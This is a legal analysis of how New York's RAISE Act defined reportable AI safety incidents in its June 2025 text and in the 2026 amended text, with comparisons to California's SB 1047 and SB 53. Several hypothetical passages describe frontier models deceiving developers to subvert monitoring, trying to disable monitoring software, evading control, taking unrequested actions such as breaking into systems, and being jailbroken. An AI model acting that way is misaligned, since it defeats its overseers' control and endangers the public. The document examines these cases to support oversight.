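# What counts as a safety incident under New York's RAISE Act, before and after the amendments agreed in 2025

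## How the RAISE Act was passed, signed and replaced

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It requires the companies that build those models to publish how they manage the risk of mass casualties or enormous financial loss, and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue large companies that don't comply. The legislature passed the first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, after she and legislative leaders had agreed to replace it. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

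Among many other changes, the replacement redefined the events that a company has to report. The June 2025 text used the term "safety incident" and included some events that had hurt nobody but gave evidence of growing danger. The amended text uses "critical safety incident" and requires actual harm, with one exception for deceptive behaviour by a model. A developer does not have to file an incident report for an event outside the amended definition, even if the event worries its own engineers.

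Both texts define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), though each adds its own conditions. Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model outside the developer's control, which is why both definitions of a safety incident include a clause about unauthorized access to weights.

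### Whom each text covers

The June 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or Bill S6953-B, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also counted smaller models that a developer had trained from a frontier model or its outputs (knowledge distillation) at a computing cost above $5 million. The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The bill priced computing at average published US cloud rates, so a company could not fall below the cost thresholds by using its own cheaper chips.

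The amended text, in the New York State Senate's bill S8828, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the cost test and the distillation clause. It counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

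Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, including companies below $500 million, although accounts of the change often give the impression that the law no longer covers those companies. Only large frontier developers must publish a full safety framework and file ownership details with the state. The clause on civil penalties also mentions only large developers, so a small developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing that penalty.

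The amended text is broader than the June 2025 text in one respect, because it also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million. There will be more such models if computing keeps getting cheaper.

Both texts apply only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and both exempt academic research at accredited universities. The amended text also exempts Empire AI, a public-private research consortium in the state.

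### A bill signed on condition of its replacement

According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, New York's legislature by long custom holds a bill it has passed until the governor asks for it, which may not happen until the end of the year if the bill is contentious. For example, lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, but the governor waited until 22 December to request it, then vetoed it. Once a bill arrives, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act.

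The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or ask for a chapter amendment, so called because each new law is numbered as a chapter in the year's volume of laws. She negotiates the changes with the sponsors and legislative leaders. If they agree, she signs the bill as it passed, and the leaders then introduce a second bill that makes the changes. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, these can range from technical adjustments to a serious weakening of the original. Until the second bill becomes law, which took fourteen weeks for the RAISE Act, the statute book contains a text that neither side intends to keep.

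Politicians agreed on the "2025 amendments" that year, but neither house voted on them until 28 January 2026. The dates below come mostly from two copies of the legislature's log, Open States' *S 6953* (2025) and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Senator Andrew Gounardes introduces S6953 |
| 3 and 9 June 2025 | The Senate reprints the bill with changes, as S6953-A and then S6953-B |
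| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass S6953-B |
| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers it to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs it |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces the amending bill, S8828 |
| 28 January 2026 | The Senate passes S8828 |
| 11 March 2026 | The Assembly passes S8828 |
| 20 March 2026 | The legislature delivers it to the governor |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs it as chapter 96 of 2026 |
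| 1 January 2027 | The amended text takes effect |

The Senate print of the amending bill is dated 8 January. Some law firms give the date as 6 January, but they may be referring to the Assembly's companion bill, A9449.

### The bargaining of December 2025

In the week the bill reached Hochul, her office sent the legislature an opening proposal that crossed out every line and substituted, nearly word for word, the text of SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that California's governor had signed on 29 September. Several of the first reports, including Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), relied on unnamed people who had read the draft. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) is based on a copy of the draft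 itself and agrees on the main point.

The redraft replaced the computing-cost test with the $500 million revenue test. It left out the June 2025 ban on deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It extended the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, except where someone's life was in imminent danger, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million for any violation, according to Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*. Lapowsky reported that developers would have to disclose an incident only after harm had occurred, whereas the June 2025 text had also covered "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk.

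The redraft also dropped distillation. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook", since the sponsors had aimed the clause at companies like DeepSeek. That complaint is weaker than it seems, because under the June 2025 wording, a company that distilled a single model for $5 million had made a frontier model but became a "large developer" with duties under the bill only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

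Gounardes and his co-sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, wanted a law stronger than California's SB 53, which they regarded as a starting point. City & State reported that legislators received the redraft as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The paper's sources thought a veto was likely unless Hochul compromised, because legislative leaders would not pass a straight copy of the California law.

Hochul was under pressure from several sides. The trade group Tech:NYC wanted the California text. Leading the Future, a political fund with money from the technology industry, was running ads against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Dozens of parents asked Hochul to sign the bill with minimal changes. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Hochul acknowledged that the order had become part of her decision, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften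 New York’s AI bill* (2025).

The settlement kept Hochul's redraft as its base text but put back some of what the sponsors had lost. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives the fullest account of what each side obtained. The settlement restored the 72-hour deadline and the rule that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. Developers would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks; the redraft had said "approach". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, since named DIGIT, would administer the law, with broader authority than its California counterpart. The maximum fine for repeat violations rose to $3 million.

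Hochul got nearly everything else. City & State reported that the sponsors had given up two major components, the computing-cost test and the ban on releasing unsafe models. The California text also brought in the narrower definition of an incident, which City & State did not list among the losses. Bores said the deal had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety".

In the memorandum she issued when signing the bill, Hochul wrote that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and that the legislature had agreed to "certain clarifications". The second bill, S8828, goes beyond clarification by repealing the first bill's entire article and enacting a new one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memorandum. Under one of the clarifications in the memorandum,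 if an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. S8828 contains no such clause.

### Was the June 2025 text ever in force?

The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act was probably in force for eight days before it was replaced. Under a standard clause, it would take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026. The New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) supports this date because it lists chapters 666, 675 and 707 of 2025 as taking effect on 19 March, and the RAISE Act is chapter 699, according to the *2025 End of Session Report*. The Assembly's list omits the RAISE Act itself, but the list may be a selection, so the omission is only weak evidence against the date.

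On 19 March the amending bill had passed both houses but had not reached Governor Hochul. The legislature delivered it the next day, and she signed it on 27 March. Section 3 of S8828 changes the effective date of the 2025 law from the ninetieth day to 1 January 2027, and section 5 makes that change effective "immediately", meaning from the day she signed. Nothing in the bill makes the change retroactive. On a plain reading, the June 2025 text was therefore law in New York from 19 March until Hochul signed the postponement.

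The original RAISE Act would have required a large developer to disclose a safety incident to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services within 72 hours of learning of it. A developer that failed to do so could have been fined up to $10 million.

A court would more likely treat the new starting date of 1 January 2027 as suspending the June 2025 text, but a very literal reading would keep the old definition in force until the end of 2026. On that reading, the 2025 law had already taken effect on 19 March, and the later change to its starting date did not suspend it. The old text would then remain until 2027, because the section of S8828 that repeals it takes effect only when the 2025 law does. The legislature cannot have meant this. Practitioners also treat the old text as suspended, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*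 (2026) describes the 2027 date as additional time for developers to prepare.

No official or lawyer seems to have discussed the eight-day gap in public. Before it opened, a few lawyers assumed the ninety-day clause would apply as written. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, wrote in the *New York Law Journal* that the law would become enforceable ninety days after signature, in the spring. Palfreyman (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies*, wrote of a "2026 effective date". Others already used the date in the coming amendment. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) gave 1 January 2027, citing "reports" because the final text was not yet out. None of these lawyers asked what would happen if the amendment arrived late, and the question may never need an answer unless someone tries to enforce the old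 text against something that happened during the gap.

### Summaries that mix the two texts

Because the governor signed the original act and its replacement fourteen weeks apart, secondary sources still confuse the two. The confusion began on the day of the first signing, when the governor's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, described fines of $1 million and $3 million "under the new law". The law she had just signed set them at $10 million and $30 million.

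Law firms then had to explain a statute whose terms were to be replaced by a bill that did not exist yet. Some did this carefully. *New York's RAISE Act* (Loring, 2026), for example, opened with a note separating the statute "as literally enacted" from the version that lawmakers had promised. Others mixed the two versions. The December note by Davis Wright Tremaine combines the June 2025 coverage tests and threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries with the later fines and regulator, a combination that was never law. It also lists a yearly independent audit, which S6953-B does not require.

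The confusion continued after the second signing. Cooley's comparison, published four days later, is useful on most points, but it attributes to the "original" Act both an audit requirement and a section protecting employees who report dangers. The text that Hochul signed in December has neither; they may come from an earlier print. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* cites the wrong print of the bill, A6453-A, and gives an effective date of 1 July 2027. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) carries a machine-written summary that defines a frontier model as one that passes 10^26 operations or costs more than $100 million, whereas the bill required both.

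The bills themselves are therefore the best source for the definition of an incident. In section 1420 of the General Business Law, S6953-B defines "safety incident" in subdivision 13, and S8828 defines "critical safety incident" in subdivision 4.

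## The definition the legislature passed in June 2025

Subdivision 13 defined a safety incident as either "a known incidence of critical harm" or an incident of one of four kinds that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

In the order of the New York State Senate's final print, S6953-B, the four kinds were:

- autonomous behaviour by a frontier model that no user had requested
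- the theft, accidental release or escape of a frontier model's weights, or someone's unauthorized access to them or malicious use of them
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

### Which incidents needed evidence of risk

The evidence test applied only to the four listed kinds of incident. A developer that knew of a critical harm had to report it whether or not the harm revealed anything about future risk. The grammar is fairly clear, because "or" joins two separate noun phrases, "a known incidence" and "an incident of the following kinds", and the test comes directly after the second, with no comma to suggest that it also applies to the first. Courts normally attach a qualifying phrase to the nearest words it fits. Applying the test to known harm would also be absurd, because a developer whose model had helped to kill a hundred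 people would have to decide whether those deaths were evidence that such deaths had become more likely before knowing whether it had to report them.

In a July 2025 summary, the law firm Willkie (2025) separated known harm from the evidence test in the same way. But its one-line definition left out the four kinds of incident, and without them any event that provided the required evidence would be reportable.

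The word "known" is harder to interpret because the bill did not specify who had to know. Presumably it meant the developer, since the 72 hours ran from when the developer learned of the incident. But a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred could also start the 72 hours, which fits badly with a definition that requires knowledge. Read literally, the definition would let a developer wait for confirmation if it had good reason to suspect, but was not sure, that its model had helped with a mass poisoning. The developer could not have waited if the events also fitted one of the four kinds, for example because the poisoner had evaded a ban on his account. In most real catastrophes, the events probably would have fitted one.

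### What counted as critical harm

Every safety incident had to involve critical harm or evidence of a greater risk of it, so the definition of critical harm also limited what had to be reported. Subdivision 7 set the threshold at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damages "to rights in money or property". It did not require all the casualties to come from one event. A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, which also had to occur in one of two ways.

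One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An example would be a group relying on a model's advice to grow and release a pathogen, even if people made every decision.

The other was conduct by an AI model, acting "with no meaningful human intervention", that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it. Only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence counted, along with soliciting or aiding them. An example would be an unsupervised AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) stealing $1 billion from bank accounts.

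The comparison with a human meant nobody had to prove that a model has intentions, but someone would still have to decide what the hypothetical human intended. Taking money, for example, is theft only if the taker means to steal it. A court would probably infer that intent from the conduct, as courts do with real defendants.

The clause referred to any "artificial intelligence model", so the model that committed the crime did not have to be a frontier model. A small model could qualify if a developer's frontier model had materially enabled the small model's actions, for instance by writing the software that ran it.

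These two ways left a large gap. If a hacker directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid and hundreds of people died, the deaths would not have been a critical harm, because the attack involved no listed weapon and the hacker's intervention was plainly meaningful. A conventional bombing would also have fallen outside the definition, however much a model helped the bomber.

Subdivision 7 also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people chose to do. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted as the result of the developer's activities only under three conditions:

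- The developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in bringing the harm about.
- The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

These ideas are familiar from negligence and product liability law. In the pathogen example, a developer that had released its model with no filter on questions about dangerous viruses might well meet all three conditions. If the model had only repeated a fact from a standard textbook, the developer probably would not.

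The conditions gave developers an argument for not reporting some near misses, which the drafters may not have intended. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights from a company with excellent security. The company could argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented whatever the thieves did next, so any later attack would fall outside "critical harm" and the theft was not evidence of an increased risk of it. On that argument, the most careful developers would have the least to report. The wording allows this reading, though a court might well reject it, since the duty was meant to ensure that the state was told about this sort of event.

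### The four kinds of incident

On their own, the four kinds would have covered an enormous number of trivial events. The evidence test was what made the list workable.

The clause on autonomy covered a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Without the test, that could include a coding assistant that was asked to fix one error and also tidied the rest of the file, which a popular product might do thousands of times a day. The test would exclude nearly all of these cases, because a tidied file is no evidence of a coming disaster. It would probably include a model that, during an ordinary office task, searched for passwords and used them to break into another company's computers. Such a break-in is a small version of the unsupervised crime in the definition of critical harm.

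For model weights, the bill listed theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access and escape. An engineer who opened a folder of weights the day after her permission expired would have had unauthorized access to them, but her mistake would be little evidence of a risk of mass casualties. A copy of the weights on a criminal group's server would be much stronger evidence, because the group could remove the model's safeguards. Publishing weights on purpose would not have been an incident under this clause, since the release was not inadvertent, but someone's later malicious use of those weights could have been.

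The bill's phrase "technical or administrative controls" covered both software and rules for staff. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens is a technical control, and a rule that two people must approve any change to a model is an administrative one. The clause specifically included controls on who can modify a frontier model, presumably because someone who can retrain a model can often train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If a filter went down for ten minutes and nobody asked the model anything dangerous, the developer could reasonably have decided that it did not have to report the failure. It would have had to report if it found in its logs that a user had obtained instructions for a nerve agent during that time.

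The test mattered most for unauthorized use. Two colleagues who share a password are using a model without authorization, and so is a customer who hides his location because the company does not sell in his country. Almost none of this use relates to critical harm. A reportable case might be a user the company had banned for asking about toxins who came back under a false name to continue the work.

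One event could fit several kinds of incident. For example, a theft of model weights involves unauthorized access and usually a failed control. The overlap caused no problem because the developer had to report the incident only once.

The events that fitted none of the four kinds are more important. Suppose a developer's own testers ask a version of a new model without safeguards to design a pathogen, and it produces a workable design. This would be strong evidence of increased risk, but it would not have been a safety incident, because the model did what its users requested, the weights stayed where they were, no control failed and the testers had permission. The developer would have had to deal with it under other parts of the bill, such as the duty to put safeguards in place and the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

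The definition was therefore narrower than "any sign of danger" but wider than some summaries suggested. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*, for example, listed a duty to "disclose major incidents" among the bill's main requirements, a phrase that fits known harm better than a failed break-in attempt.

### Terms the bill left undefined

Much of the definition depended on the evidence test, and the bill defined neither "demonstrable" nor "increased".

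"Demonstrable" most naturally describes evidence that a developer could show to somebody else, such as a log or a test result. The word applies to the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so on a literal reading a developer would have had to report a tiny increase in risk that it could document but not a large one that its staff only suspected. A developer's lawyers might have argued that the word requires something closer to proof.

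"Increased" needs a baseline, and the bill supplied none. Suppose a model has been on sale for six months when it starts deceiving users about what it has done, without anyone asking it to. There are at least three ways to judge whether the risk has increased:

- **Against the risk the day before.** It may not have increased at all, because the model is the same and only the developer's knowledge has changed.
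- **Against the developer's own earlier estimate.** It has increased if the developer had assumed that the model was honest.
- **Against a world without the model.** It has almost certainly increased, but so it would have for nearly any incident with a powerful model.

The developer's earlier estimate seems the best baseline, because an incident can be "evidence of" a danger that already existed. But a developer that had predicted the deception in its safety protocol could then argue that the incident only confirmed its estimate, while a competitor that hadn't predicted it would have to report the same behaviour.

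The bill did not define "critical failure" either. The phrase could mean the complete failure of any control, or any failure of an especially important one. The difference matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions it would normally refuse. One successful jailbreak defeats an important control, but only for one user and perhaps only once. It is unclear whether one success would have been a critical failure and, if not, how many it would have taken.

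The phrase "request of a user" works well for a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, but less well for an agent, which chooses its own steps. If a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight and it reads her email to find her travel dates, it is unclear whether she requested that. A narrow reading would count only what she typed, so nearly everything an agent does would be unrequested. A broad reading would count whatever helped to book the flight, which could excuse much alarming behaviour, such as breaking into the airline's system to get a discount. A sensible court would look for something in between, perhaps the steps an ordinary user would expect. The bill also did not define "user", so it was unclear whether the term covered a researcher running an experiment or another AI model giving instructions.

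S6953-B gave no agency the power to settle these questions by issuing rules, though the attorney general could have published informal guidance or brought a test case. Each report had to state why the incident qualified, so developers would also have had to argue their own interpretations in writing. They would not have had to explain a decision not to report an incident, and most doubtful cases would have gone unreported.

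### Where the wording came from

Most of the definition came from SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The legislature passed that bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Assemblymember Bores introduced the RAISE Act in New York in March 2025. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* described his bill as "inspired by" SB 1047, and Miller (2025), in *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval*, called it "modeled after" SB 1047.

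The enrolled version of California's SB 1047, the final text that both houses passed, required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident". It listed the same four kinds of incident as the RAISE Act, in the same order and with much of the same wording. New York's drafters made two significant changes.

The first change was to the test for an incident. Under SB 1047, an incident had to be something that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". New York required only that it provide evidence of an increased risk. A theft of model weights would pass both tests, because it increases the risk and is evidence of the increase. But if a company catches its model trying to disable its monitoring software, the discovery creates no new danger and may reduce the risk, since the company can now respond. A developer could plausibly have argued that SB 1047 did not cover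 such a discovery, which fits New York's wording much better.

The second change was to unauthorized use, which SB 1047 covered only where someone used the model "to cause or materially enable critical harm". New York dropped that condition and relied on the evidence test alone, so an early or clumsy attempt could more easily count.

New York also kept a safety reporting requirement that California seemed to be abandoning. According to MultiState, when Bores introduced his bill, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had just added language to SB 53 that protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing cloud but left out SB 1047's safety reporting requirements. Wiener later added incident reporting with a different definition, which New York eventually adopted.

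The New York bill changed as it went through the legislature. The table compares SB 1047 with the New York State Assembly's first print of the bill and the two later prints from the New York State Senate. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, dates the Assembly print to 5 March 2025.

| | SB 1047 (August 2024) | A6453 (5 March 2025) | S6953-A (3 June 2025) | S6953-B (9 June 2025) |
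|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known critical harm listed separately | No | No | No | Yes |
| Test for the four kinds | Demonstrably increases the risk | Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk | Same as A6453 | Same as A6453 |
| Size of critical harm | Mass casualties or, for most routes, $500 million | 100 people or $1 billion | Same as A6453 | Same as A6453 |
| Human role in a crime by an AI model | Limited | Limited | Limited | None that is meaningful |
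| When harm by another person counts | No separate clause | Developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Same as A6453 | Developer was a substantial factor, and the conduct was foreseeable and preventable |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Attorney general | Homeland security division | Both |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 10% and 30% of the model's computing cost, only for the most serious violations | 5% and 15% of total computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |

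The four kinds of incident and the evidence test kept the same wording in all three New York prints. The June print, S6953-B, changed the definition of critical harm, which also narrowed the reporting of near misses. Under the earlier wording, a crime by an AI model could count even if a person was loosely supervising it, but S6953-B required that there be no meaningful human intervention. It also narrowed reporting by setting stricter conditions on harm by other people. Under the earlier prints, a developer's activities only had to make that harm "substantially easier or more likely".

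New York's list of critical harms was also shorter than SB 1047's from the start. SB 1047 included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them, and had a clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. None of the three New York prints has either provision. New York was broader in one respect, because it lacked SB 1047's exclusion for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere.

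The drafters added known harm to the definition only on 9 June, three days before the final vote. They inserted the new words in front of a sentence that already contained the evidence test, which confirms that the test applied only to the four kinds. Before this addition, a catastrophe that fitted none of the four kinds would not have been reportable, however many people had died. An example is a chemical weapon attack by someone who had full permission to use the model and whose requests no control was meant to stop.

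The New York State Senate's print of 3 June also explains the law firms' mistakes about a yearly audit and protection for employees. It still had both provisions, which the legislature removed before it voted. The print also used the term "critical safety incident" once, without defining it, in a clause on sharing reports with the attorney general. S6953-B dropped that clause.

### The duty to report

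S6953-B gave a large developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general and the homeland security division. The period began when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. This wording also came almost unchanged from SB 1047. The bill did not specify which starting point applied if they differed, but the reasonable-belief clause would have had little purpose unless the earlier one applied. On that reading, a company that found strong signs of a theft on Monday could not have waited until its investigators were certain on Friday.

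The report could be short. It had to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary by a strong supporter of the bill, described the bill as a whole as "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs on developers. That is a fair description of the paperwork for incident reports, but it might have been much harder to decide within three days whether an event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk than to write the report.

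The reporting duty did not depend on whether the developer had released the model, so it could have applied to incidents in internal testing. But it would not have covered a company training its first frontier model, because a company became a large developer only after it had trained one. The bill required no follow-up report and set no rules for what the two agencies should do with the reports or whether they should keep them confidential.

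The fine for a developer that failed to report depended on the severity of the violation, up to the maximum of $10 million or $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply. The same penalties applied to a developer that knowingly made false or materially misleading statements in its report. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue for a violation.

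The fixed maximums favoured the biggest companies. Under the percentages in the Assembly's first print, a developer that had spent $200 million on computing to train its frontier models would have faced the same limits, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced limits of $50 million and $150 million. SB 1047 had higher percentages, but they applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, which a late report would seldom have done. In New York the attorney general could have sought a penalty for a late report even if the incident had harmed nobody.

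## The definition that replaced it, compared with California's

S8828 repeals the whole of article 44-B and enacts a new article under the same number, with California's definition of a critical safety incident in place of the old one. Subdivision 4 of the new section 1420, in the print of the New York State Senate (2026), lists four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), if it results in death or bodily injury
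- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation meant to elicit that behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

The clauses on weights, catastrophic risk and loss of control all require actual harm, but a developer has to report deception even if the model has hurt nobody. California's law uses the same wording, and *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI, also identifies deception as the only exception to the harm requirement.

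Someone who relied on law firms' alerts could easily miss the change to the definition of an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists changes to which companies count as large, the size of the fines and the starting date, but not the change to the definition.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Two of the four clauses depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which has roughly the same role as "critical harm" had in the June 2025 text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" chance that a developer's work on, storage of or use of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The earlier term, "critical harm", referred to a disaster that had already happened.

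It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

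Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, considered the weapons standard of "expert-level assistance" easier to meet than the June 2025 requirement that a developer's activities cause or materially enable the harm. In one respect it is harder to meet, because a model that helps a terrorist repair an ordinary crop sprayer might materially enable an attack without giving expert-level help. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so it is also unclear whether "expert" means a graduate student or a veteran of a weapons programme.

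The list of crimes is much shorter than in the June 2025 text, which also covered crimes such as arson and manslaughter. If an unsupervised model recklessly shut down the ventilators in several hospitals, the deaths would probably be manslaughter, so they would count only if the shutdown was a cyberattack or the model had evaded someone's control. "Cyberattack" is an addition, and the bill doesn't define it or require that the attack be a crime.

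The condition about human involvement has also changed. Under the June 2025 text, a crime by a model counted if no human meaningfully intervened. Under the amended text, meaningful supervision or oversight is enough to exclude it. An engineer who watches twenty agents on a dashboard and doesn't notice that one of them is emptying bank accounts has not intervened, but she was arguably supervising. Much would depend on whether a court thought her supervision "meaningful".

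The Institute for Law & AI points out that if a human directs a model to commit a cyberattack, murder or theft, the risk falls outside the California definition however large the attack. The June 2025 text had the same gap, so the amendments did not create it. The clause on evading control might close it. A jailbroken model does what its user wants and breaks its developer's rules, so a literal reader could say it has evaded the developer's control. But the clause describes something the model does, and in a jailbreak it is the user who evades control.

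The words "single incident" are new to New York's law. The Institute for Law & AI says that a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times might not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. Similarly, if a model stole $1,000 from each of two million people over a year, the developer could argue that the $2 billion loss came from two million separate incidents.

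The definition has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This excludes a fact from a chemistry textbook, but not a recipe available only from rival chatbots. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a military operation that used a model. The third covers harm that a frontier model caused together with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. It adds almost nothing, since the definition already requires a material contribution. Under a separate section, a fall in share value is not property damage.

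The amended text drops the three conditions that the June 2025 text placed on harm caused by other people. A material contribution to the harm is now enough, so a developer can no longer defend itself by arguing that no reasonable measure would have prevented the theft of its model.

The new definition of a frontier model also narrows the law. A frontier model must now be a foundation model, meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. The June 2025 text covered any AI model that passed its thresholds. A protein-design model trained only on genetic sequences might now fall outside the law, however much computing power it used.

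### When a risk "materializes"

A developer must report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but the bill doesn't say when a risk has materialized. Suppose a cult uses a model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and releases it in a crowded station, but the agent is impure and two people die. The cult had an ordinary account, nobody stole any weights, and nobody lost control of the model, so whether the developer must report the deaths depends on how that phrase is read.

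On a narrow reading, a risk materializes only when the feared outcome occurs. The law defines the risk as one of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses, so under this reading the developer would not have to report an incident because of two deaths alone.

On a wider reading, the risk materializes when the dangerous event takes place, however much harm follows. The wording gives this some support, since it refers to harm resulting from the materialization, as if the two were separate. If only a full catastrophe counted, the drafters could have written "a catastrophe". The clause also sets no minimum for the harm. And in the findings at the start of S8828, the legislature said that timely reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", which is hard to reconcile with requiring a report only after there are more than 50 victims.

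The narrow reading is closer to how people use the word, and a court deciding whether to fine a company for not reporting would probably hesitate to adopt the wider one. A cautious developer would report the attack on the station anyway, because the form is short and a developer that doesn't file it may have to explain why to a prosecutor. On either reading, the clause excludes an incident that could never have hurt more than 50 people. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar complaint about California's whistleblower rules, which apparently don't cover an employee who foresees 49 deaths.

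Because the definition covers only "foreseeable" risks, a disaster that nobody could have foreseen would involve no catastrophic risk, and so none would have materialized. Taken literally, the clause would excuse a developer from reporting the most surprising catastrophes, which are the ones the state would most want to hear about. The June 2025 text did not have this problem when a model caused a disaster by itself, because it required foreseeability only when another person had inflicted the harm. Courts would surely resist the literal reading, since a company would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen a kind of disaster that the statute itself describes.

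### Stolen weights and lost control

Under the clause on weights, a theft becomes reportable only once someone dies or is injured as a result. A single minor injury is enough.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights in March, and the developer notices within a day. In October, buyers of the stolen copy use it to attack a clinic's computers, and a patient dies. In December, the police find the copy on a seized server and tell the developer. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts running only then, so the developer owes the state no incident report during the nine months after the theft, even though it knows that criminals have its model.

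A developer can't see what a stolen copy of its model does on someone else's machines. Unless investigators find the link, the developer will probably never learn that the theft led to an injury, so the duty to report will never arise.

California added this condition in the last amendments to its bill. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary published after the signing, marks the words "death or bodily injury" as new in the clauses on both weights and loss of control. Under the earlier wording, theft alone would presumably have been enough. The same amendments added the exclusions for public information and federal activity. New York's negotiators started from California's final bill, so they inherited both changes.

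The clause on weights covers some attacks that a human directs, because it applies regardless of what the model did or who instructed it. If a gang uses a stolen model to plan an assault on one person, the theft has arguably resulted in bodily injury. If the gang planned the same assault using the developer's own service, no part of the definition would apply. If the gang used the stolen model to steal $900 million without hurting anyone, the clause on weights would not apply, and the loss would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

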